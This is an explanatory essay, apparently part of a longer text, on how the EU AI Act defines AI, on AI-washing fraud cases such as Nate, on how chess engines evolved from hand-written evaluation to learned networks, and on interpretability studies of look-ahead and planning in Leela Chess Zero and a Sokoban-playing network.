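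One way to resolve the conflict is to look at what the regression is used for. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, read paragraph 42 as excluding regression only when it helps with mathematical optimisation. In paragraph 45, the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". A regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is part of a decision-making model, so the ICCL concluded that it is an AI system. By the same reasoning, the spam filter is also an AI system.

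This is probably the most sensible reading, but it leaves some cases hard to classify. Google's travel-time network supplies predictions to a hand-written program that ranks routes, much as the satellite model supplies predictions to a program that allocates bandwidth. The app also uses those predictions to show drivers an arrival time. Ranking routes resembles an excluded system, while showing an arrival time resembles an ordinary AI prediction, even though both rely on the same parameters.

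The European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques in paragraph 39, but excludes the minimax chess program in paragraph 48, although minimax is a search method. A rule that values a rook above a bishop is also specialist knowledge, and people wrote it down in much the same way as an expert system's rule about symptoms. This makes it hard to distinguish the two kinds of program by saying that an expert system reasons from specialist knowledge while a chess program only calculates.

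The 2026 amendment makes it harder to dismiss the conflict as loose drafting by the Commission. The European Union used it to add a list of categories for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and one category includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation". This wording implies that some search programs are AI, though not that all are, and neither text gives a way to tell which.

Arthur Samuel's draughts player used minimax, like the excluded chess program, but it learned most of its weights from play, so the exclusion for classical heuristics wouldn't clearly apply to it. If a programmer had typed in the same weights, the program would have chosen the same moves but probably fallen outside the definition.

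Stranger still, the Commission concedes in paragraph 49 that some systems technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them from the definition of AI because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Suppose a bakery chain trains one neural network per shop to forecast bread sales. In a shop where sales depend on the weather, the network forecasts better than the shop's average sales would, so it counts as AI. In a shop where sales hardly vary, the network does no better than the average, so paragraph 49, read literally, excludes it, even though the code and training method are the same. The Commission probably had only simple averages in mind, since all its examples are of that kind, but its wording also covers the network in the second shop.

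### Critics and defenders

The ICCL also argued that the Commission's text contradicts the Act. According to recital 12, a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and the ICCL argued that any one of the three is enough. Yet the Commission wrote that the excluded optimisation models can infer without going beyond basic data processing. The ICCL also considered a method's age irrelevant and called the argument from performance an excuse. It was responding to the February text, but the July version still contains the passages it criticised.

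In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters doubted that a sharp line was possible. It contrasted AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, with the old arcade game Frogger. Both are easy to classify, but there is no obvious point between them where software becomes AI. Linklaters found the optimisation exclusion odd because many AI tools solve optimisation problems. Training an AI system is itself an optimisation problem. The firm also objected that the weather exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its technology, and that "logic-based" is a poor test because all programs use logic.

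Linklaters would have preferred a practical presumption, for example that only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count as AI for now. That would be easier to apply, but it would leave out the expert systems that recital 12 was written to include, so the Commission could hardly have adopted it without departing from the Act.

The Commission can reasonably defend its guidelines. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, asks for an assessment of each system and offers no complete list of which systems qualify. It also says the "vast majority" of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Linklaters agreed that the uncertainty may matter little in practice, because the strictest duties apply to a few uses that generally need sophisticated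 technology.

That last assumption is doubtful for some of the most important uses. Assessing creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list, and lenders have used logistic regression for decades. Because the method is simple and well established, a lender could cite paragraph 42 to argue that its scoring model isn't AI. The ICCL's reading would defeat that argument, but no court has confirmed it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the definition "really matters", since banned practices carry fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Social scoring is one of those practices, and it too can be done with a simple formula.

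### What changed in 2026

The 2026 amendment, which came into force on 27 July, did not change the definition of an AI system. It mainly changed the timetable. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, begin on 2 August 2028.

Much of the Act already applies (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The first bans date from February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The draft guidelines the Commission published in 2026 cover which AI systems are high-risk (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission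 draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*), so the July 2025 text appears to remain the current guidance on what counts as AI.

### False claims of AI

US authorities use general laws against fraud and deception to pursue companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating their AI. These cases depend on whether a company misled its customers or investors about what its product did, so they don't require a legal boundary between AI and other software.

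The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, launched a campaign called Operation AI Comply in 2024. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the agency to review investigations that might unduly burden innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Enforcement continued, and in May 2026 the FTC acted against three marketing companies over a supposedly AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted this as the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024 and noted that seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. Holland & Knight (2026) reported more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two law firms evidently define AI washing differently.

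The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused the advertising company Kubient of telling investors that its AI tool had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, when the company had analysed "no actual data". Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to separate criminal charges and received a prison sentence of a year and a day, according to Quinn Emanuel.

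The best-known case concerns Nate, a shopping app that Albert Saniger founded in 2018. According to Leiva (2025), Saniger marketed the app as working "like magic" through AI, machine learning and neural networks. A customer who found a pair of trainers on any shopping site could tap once, and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and complete the order. Saniger told investors that the app did this without human intervention, except in a few unusual cases.

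The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand, while the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Nate did have some AI, which Saniger had bought from another company and hired data scientists to develop, but it never learned to complete purchases consistently. In late 2021, as the holiday season approached, he allegedly had engineers build bots to handle some orders, although he had earlier assured people that Nate didn't use "dumb bots". If these bots followed fixed scripts, as the nickname suggests, they automated orders without using the AI that investors thought they were paying for.

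Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a less extreme figure from a 2022 investigation, whose sources said that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions in 2021. Even 60% is far more than a few unusual cases.

Customers couldn't tell whether a person, a script or a trained model had filled in the form, because the trainers arrived in every case. Nate's internal dashboard recorded the automation rate. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret, sometimes calling it a trade secret.

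Nate ran out of money in January 2023 and sold its assets, according to Investment Executive's *Startup CEO charged in AI washing case*. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. In a parallel civil case, the SEC accuses him of raising more than $42 million through false statements (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). The SEC wants him to repay the gains with interest, pay penalties and be banned from serving as a company officer or director. In December 2025, MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* reported that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and could live in Spain on a $250,000 bond. No verdict has been reported since, and the allegations remain unproven.

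## What changed when chess programs learned to judge positions?

The chess program that the European Commission excludes from its definition of AI uses minimax search and a hand-written formula to score positions. The strongest chess programs worked this way for decades. Since 2017, developers have replaced the hand-written formula with trained networks, and in some programs they have also changed or removed the search. The rules of chess stayed the same throughout, so it is unusually easy to see what each change contributed.

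### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the four positions that could result, and a higher score is better for the program.

| Program's move | Score after the first reply | Score after the second reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Move B could lead to the best of the four positions, but a competent opponent would choose the reply that leaves the program with a score of 2. Minimax therefore takes the lowest score on the opponent's turns and the highest on the program's. Here it picks A, which guarantees at least 3. In a longer search, the program works back from the last positions in the same way, one turn at a time.

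Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. After examining A, the program has a move worth 3. The first reply to B gives 2, so B is worth at most 2 whatever the other reply leads to, and the program can skip the position worth 9. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines positions. If it had examined the 9 first, it would have had to examine the 2 as well. Chess programmers have therefore written many rules for choosing which moves to try first, such as looking at captures early or using a shallow search to sort the moves for a deeper one.

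As in Samuel's draughts program, the scores are judgments of unfinished positions. In chess programs, people wrote the rules for those judgments until recently.

### Deep Blue and the hand-written evaluation

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It linked 30 computers, each with 16 special chess chips, and examined an average of 200 million positions per second. Each chip had circuits for generating moves, running an alpha-beta search and scoring positions. The designers set out to include every scoring rule they could find in chess books. They also added rules to cover the known weaknesses of chess computers and left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

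Twenty years later the best programs still had much the same structure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish, a free program, that won the 2016 computer chess championship. Like Samuel's draughts player, it scored a position by adding up weighted features, which included the pieces on each side, how freely they could move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. If White is a pawn ahead, worth 1.0, but has an exposed king, worth −0.6, the score is 0.4. People decided which features the program should count. Stockfish's developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, so even this "hand-written" evaluation contained some numbers that no person had chosen.

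Such a score is misleading in the middle of an exchange, because a queen that has just taken a pawn may be captured on the next move. Stockfish therefore played out captures and checks before scoring a position. It also had a book of prepared openings and a table of perfect moves for endings with six or, in some cases, seven pieces.

### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced both the hand-written evaluation and the alpha-beta search. At its centre is a neural network that takes in a position and produces two kinds of output. One is a probability P for each legal move. The other is a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game, with −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The parameters start as random numbers, so at first both outputs are useless. The program improves them by playing against itself:

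1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position to a position the search has not yet reached. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move along the line.
2. The program picks its move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. The same network plays both sides.
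3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that v comes closer to z, and P comes closer to each move's share of the simulations.
5. The program plays its next games with the new parameters.

During a simulation, the program chooses at each turn the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move).

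Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move. The rest of the formula is a bonus, scaled by c, for moves that the network gives a high probability but the program has seldom tried. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a position 16 times. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 13 visits and an average of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 3 visits and an average of 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.35. The program tries B next, even though A has the better average. If B's average stays at 0.05 after that visit, its total drops to 0.30 while A's rises to 0.31, and the program goes back to A.

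Monte Carlo tree search averages many estimates, whereas minimax passes a single score up the tree. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out. With minimax, one badly wrong estimate can determine the move.

The penalty that training reduces has two main parts:

(z − v)² − (π₁ ln P₁ + π₂ ln P₂ + …),

where π is each move's share of the simulations. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. For the second part, suppose the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search ended with 200 simulations on A and 600 on B. The penalty is then 0.99, and it would have been only 0.56, its lowest possible value, if the network had produced 0.25 and 0.75. Training therefore teaches the network to predict the outcome of its own search. The next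 search starts from better estimates and gives better results, which become the next training targets.

The program played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, and its rating passed Stockfish's after four hours. Training was this fast largely because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so a single chip would have needed about five years.

### What people still supplied

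DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* describes AlphaZero's algorithms as containing no knowledge of a game beyond its basic rules. The 2017 paper lists slightly more that people supplied. They gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search needs to generate legal moves and detect the end of a game. They matched the network's structure to the board's grid. They used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to the search, and the typical length of a game to set when to stop one and call it a draw. They also wrote the search procedure, the formula for choosing moves and the training rule.

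AlphaZero learned without human games, an opening book, an endgame table or piece values, yet it arrived at much of what chess players already knew. During training it frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the numbers inside the trained network, although nothing in its objective rewarded human-like play. Samuel's rote learner had likewise picked up openings that people already knew.

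DeepMind used the same method and network design for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one design could handle all three, and credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each trained network could play only one.

### The matches against Stockfish

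In the first match, at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues then reported a match of 1,000 games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in the world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

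The other 839 games were draws. With half a point for each draw, AlphaZero scored 57% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points on chess's Elo rating scale. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%. AlphaZero was clearly better, but by a smaller margin than you would guess from the wins and losses alone.

AlphaZero looked at a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, but it did more than a thousandth of the computation because its large network needs far more arithmetic for each position than a weighted sum of features does. It also ran on four specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. DeepMind gave each program the hardware it was designed for, which is reasonable for a contest but makes it hard to compare efficiency. People later beat powerful Go programs with odd strategies, so a program that beats a strong engine may still have blind spots.

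A more basic problem is that AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both its evaluation and its search, so the match can't show how much each contributed to the result. A change to Stockfish two years later comes closer to a controlled test of learned judgment.

### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that scores positions, an idea that came from shogi programs. For a time the program contained both the network and the old hand-written evaluation, and either could supply the score for the alpha-beta search. The network is called an "efficiently updatable neural network" because one move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a search that visits millions of positions per second.

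Stockfish's developers test new versions in pairs of games, and according to the Stockfish 12 announcement, it typically wins at least ten times as many pairs against Stockfish 11 as it loses. The developers had also tuned the rest of the program to suit the network, so the network may not account for all of the improvement. Still, this comparison kept the task, the hardware and the type of search the same, which the match with AlphaZero did not.

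The hand-written approach was still improving when learned judgment overtook it. According to its developers, Stockfish 11, which had no neural network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. That is about three times the lead implied by AlphaZero's win in the 1,000-game match. The two figures come from different test conditions, so they don't show that Stockfish 11 would have won a rematch.

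The developers removed the old evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. The program's judgment now comes indirectly from self-play, because they train its network on positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They used more than 100 billion of these positions for Stockfish 18 and hundreds of billions for Stockfish 19, released in 2026. Version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and regularly wins the main computer championships.

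People still design much of Stockfish. For version 18 they added network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat, and for version 19 they removed the redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns. They also keep refining the search, which can examine over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. Like a navigation app, Stockfish has a hand-written search that uses numbers from a trained model. The switch to a learned evaluation probably turned Stockfish from ordinary software into an AI system under the EU's present definition, though someone using it to analyse a game would have noticed only better moves.

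### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) did the opposite and removed the search. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models. To make the training data, they took 10 million games that people had played online at Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

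The training was supervised learning, as with the spam filter, but the labels came from Stockfish instead of users. The network learned to take a position and a move and predict which of 128 equal bands Stockfish's estimate fell into. To play a game, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning, without working through the opponent's replies.

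In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Playing on matters because the network could switch between plans and never finish the game when several moves all looked like certain wins. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to choose among the top five moves whenever all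 five scored above 99%, so the ratings include a little help from Stockfish's search.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The ratings below use a different scale from the Lichess rating, which came from games against people.

| Program | Network's move probabilities only | Network's values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
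| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | – | 2711 |

Comparisons along a row are the most reliable, because the programs differ in size, training and the information they receive about a game. A search of 400 simulations added 440 to 690 points to networks that were already trained. Search therefore remained useful, although programs with learned judgment could manage with much less of it. A network without an explicit search may also do some look-ahead within its layers.

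The transformer's rating shows impressive generalisation, but it is weak evidence that a system can find its own way to play. Stockfish had already searched for an answer to each training question, and the network learned to approximate those 15.3 billion fixed answers without searching. Ruoss and colleagues noted that the method needs a strong engine and is unlikely to do much better than that engine. In their tournament, the transformer remained about 400 points behind Stockfish. AlphaZero's network also learned from the results of a search, but that search used the network's own estimates, and the final results of the games corrected them. Its training targets could therefore improve as the network did.

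The Leela team draws the same distinction in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), describing Ruoss and colleagues' aim as distilling a search-based algorithm rather than playing as strongly as possible. Leela's networks learn through self-play and can also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. The researchers' own match adds little support, because BT4's five wins came against a single player rated a little over 2100, far below a grandmaster.

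Imitation doesn't necessarily limit a whole program in the same way. Stockfish's current network is trained to copy Leela's judgments, but Stockfish combines this network with a much faster search and finishes ahead of Leela in championships.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A program could beat every human player by calculating further, without using any idea that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero's network and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

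When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, so that the weighted sum v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with weaker lines it had rejected. They then looked for the simplest v that satisfied

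v·z (chosen line) ≥ v·z (rejected line)

at every step, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This excluded the basic ideas that both versions had already mastered.

Most of the results were of no use, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they checked whether a concept could be taught to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for it. They trained this version on example positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if it learned more from the examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Then they checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and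 kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the scores as percentages without naming the players, and the numbers of puzzles can be worked out from the study's design.

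| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the gain may also have come from getting used to the program's style. In the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers wrote that the results "suggest" an improvement, whereas they had written "show" in the preprint.

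The low scores at the start are probably the stronger evidence. Some of the best players in the world, with time to think, missed AlphaZero's move in three puzzles out of four. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the king. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to start slowly regrouping on the other side of the board, a plan the researchers describe as the only one that keeps the advantage. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

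It is harder to establish that nobody had thought of these ideas before. The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with a sample of human games, not with everything chess players know, and Schut and colleagues acknowledged that parts of the plans were familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, which is a well-known device. The unusual part came later in its analysis, where it gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting rather than an immediate advantage. The finding is therefore best read as evidence of new combinations and priorities, and of plans that top players didn't readily find, more than of wholly unknown principles.

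Schut and colleagues suggest that some of the differences come from AlphaZero's training objective. People learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, and often simplify the position when they are ahead because they have limited time and energy. AlphaZero's training rewarded a 140-move win as much as a 40-move win, and the program sometimes chose slow plans that a tired player would avoid.

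## Can a trained network develop its own search procedure?

The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays fast games against people at grandmaster level, although they didn't give it a search procedure. It may have learned a vast number of rules of thumb about what good moves look like, or it may have learned a procedure, carried out within its layers, for working out what will happen next. Either could produce strong moves, so researchers have to examine the network's internal calculations to tell which it learned.

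Look-ahead means considering future moves before choosing the current one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and reserves "search" for a process that produces several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network could therefore look ahead along one line of play, or hold a plan, without searching.

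### Reading and changing a network's activity

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike a frozen model's parameters, these change with every input.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For a network that plays noughts and crosses, researchers might record its activations in thousands of positions, label each position by whether the centre square is taken, and train a formula like the spam filter's to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is right 98% of the time on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain that information.

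A probe may find information about future options in a network's activations even if the network makes no use of it. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible reasons. The network may have stored facts about its environment from which the options follow, it may have worked out the consequences of those facts while processing the input, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself. More than one of these can be true. To check for the third, researchers can train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, where a high score would suggest that the probe is reconstructing the answer.

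In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's activations and observe how the output changes. In the noughts-and-crosses example, they run the network on a position with an empty centre, then on the same position with the centre taken. They then copy one group of activations from the second run into the first, a technique called activation patching. If the network would have played in the centre but now plays elsewhere, those activations affected its choice. Ablation, a cruder version, sets the activations to zero or to an average value. Both can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the question, so researchers compare the results with those of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

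In the terminology of *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a probe can detect a "planning-compatible" representation in a language model, but only patching can establish that the representation causally affects the text.

### An algorithm decoded in detail

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals return to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums. It memorised those first and did badly on the rest, but much later in training its accuracy on unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

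The trained network turned numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities. A 12-hour clock is enough to show the method. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. The 9 becomes A = 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The 5 becomes B = 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine the two angles:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
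   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2 o'clock. The next step is to score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and A + B. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The right answer scores only 0.13 more than its neighbours, and the gap would be far smaller on a clock with 113 hours. The network therefore repeats the calculation with hands that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a hand that moves 150° per hour also gives the answer 2 a score of 1, but it gives the answers 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. The total is now 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours, and 1 for the answers 0 and 4, which have the next-highest scores.

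Nanda and colleagues' network relied mainly on five such speeds, or frequencies. Its performance got much worse when they removed one of these five from its output, but removing other frequencies did no harm. Training had rewarded only correct answers, and no one had supplied angles or trigonometric identities. This is good evidence that training can produce an algorithm nobody wrote into the program, whether or not the method is new to mathematics. But the network did only one kind of sum, and it applied a formula without searching.

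### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess is a harder test. Leela Chess Zero normally uses a tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only its policy network, which gives each move a probability. The network runs once per position, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. It had trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier model, which showed which moves a search favoured but not how to find them without one.

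Jenner and colleagues needed positions that rules of thumb would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

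This network has separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers can look for where it stores information about the rook move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the information would be in the activations for h4, the move's destination square, and tested guesses of this kind in three ways.

They made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's output but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying those for the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move (the quantity w·x in the spam filter's formula) by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

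Attention heads are the components that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

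Other heads correspond to the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was made by a rook, for example, the researchers blocked the information that "rook heads" carried away from that move's destination square. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

The claim that a probe can predict Leela's best move two turns ahead comes from a probe that found the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters.

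The probe shows that the information is present, and the interventions show that Leela's choice depends on it. Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but they don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

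Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't describe Leela's algorithm precisely. They studied one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines, which they would call search. They also warned that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance. The seventh move seems to be about the limit, since accuracy there was low, though still above that of a probe on a random network. The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. For example, patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect when the fourth move went to the same square as the third, but hardly any when the fifth went to the same square as the fourth.

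Cruz also examined 609 puzzles for signs that Leela considers alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network handles more than one line at a time, but doesn't show how it compares them.

Work on BT4, a newer Leela network, provides similar evidence. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identified the 100 internal features with the most influence. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and features affected others in their own set more than those in the other set. The network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, unlike an alpha-beta program that examines them one after another.

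### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled room. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one step of the game to the next. It received points for placing boxes and finishing a level and lost a little for every step. Nobody gave it a planning procedure or example solutions.

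After two billion steps of training, the network solved 99.3% of standard test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. A network with more than twice as many parameters but no memory between steps solved 97.9% and 59.4%.

Extra computation before play began improved the results further. Taufeeque and colleagues provided it by showing the network the opening position several times and ignoring the moves it chose. Six such steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

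A network that only matched positions to stored moves would be unlikely to improve when it saw the same picture again. The researchers used probes to see what changed. One probe predicted the direction in which each box would leave each square, and it was right for over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The predicted paths became longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

Interventions showed that a probe can predict behaviour fairly well from information that mostly doesn't drive it. When the researchers edited the activations to change the predicted direction of a box, the box moved as intended in 49% of cases. A probe for the player's own path scored 72 out of 100, against 86 for the box probe, on a measure that combines missed and false predictions. But editing the activations it read changed the player's move as intended in only 7% of cases.

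The network had learned to gain computing time by sometimes walking the player in a circle near the start of a level, despite the penalty for each step. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six extra computing steps, about three quarters of these circles disappeared.

The researchers found a plan in the network but no clear sign of search. They couldn't find a value attached to each competing plan, and the benefit of extra steps didn't correlate with the work required by A*, the route-finding method that Hart and colleagues published in 1968. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do search as they define it.

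A later study explained much of the mechanism. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers found that the network stores its plan in grids of activations that match the squares of the level. A high number on a square in a "right" grid, for example, means that a box reaching that square will go right. They called these grids path channels. The network builds a route as follows:

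1. It places short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
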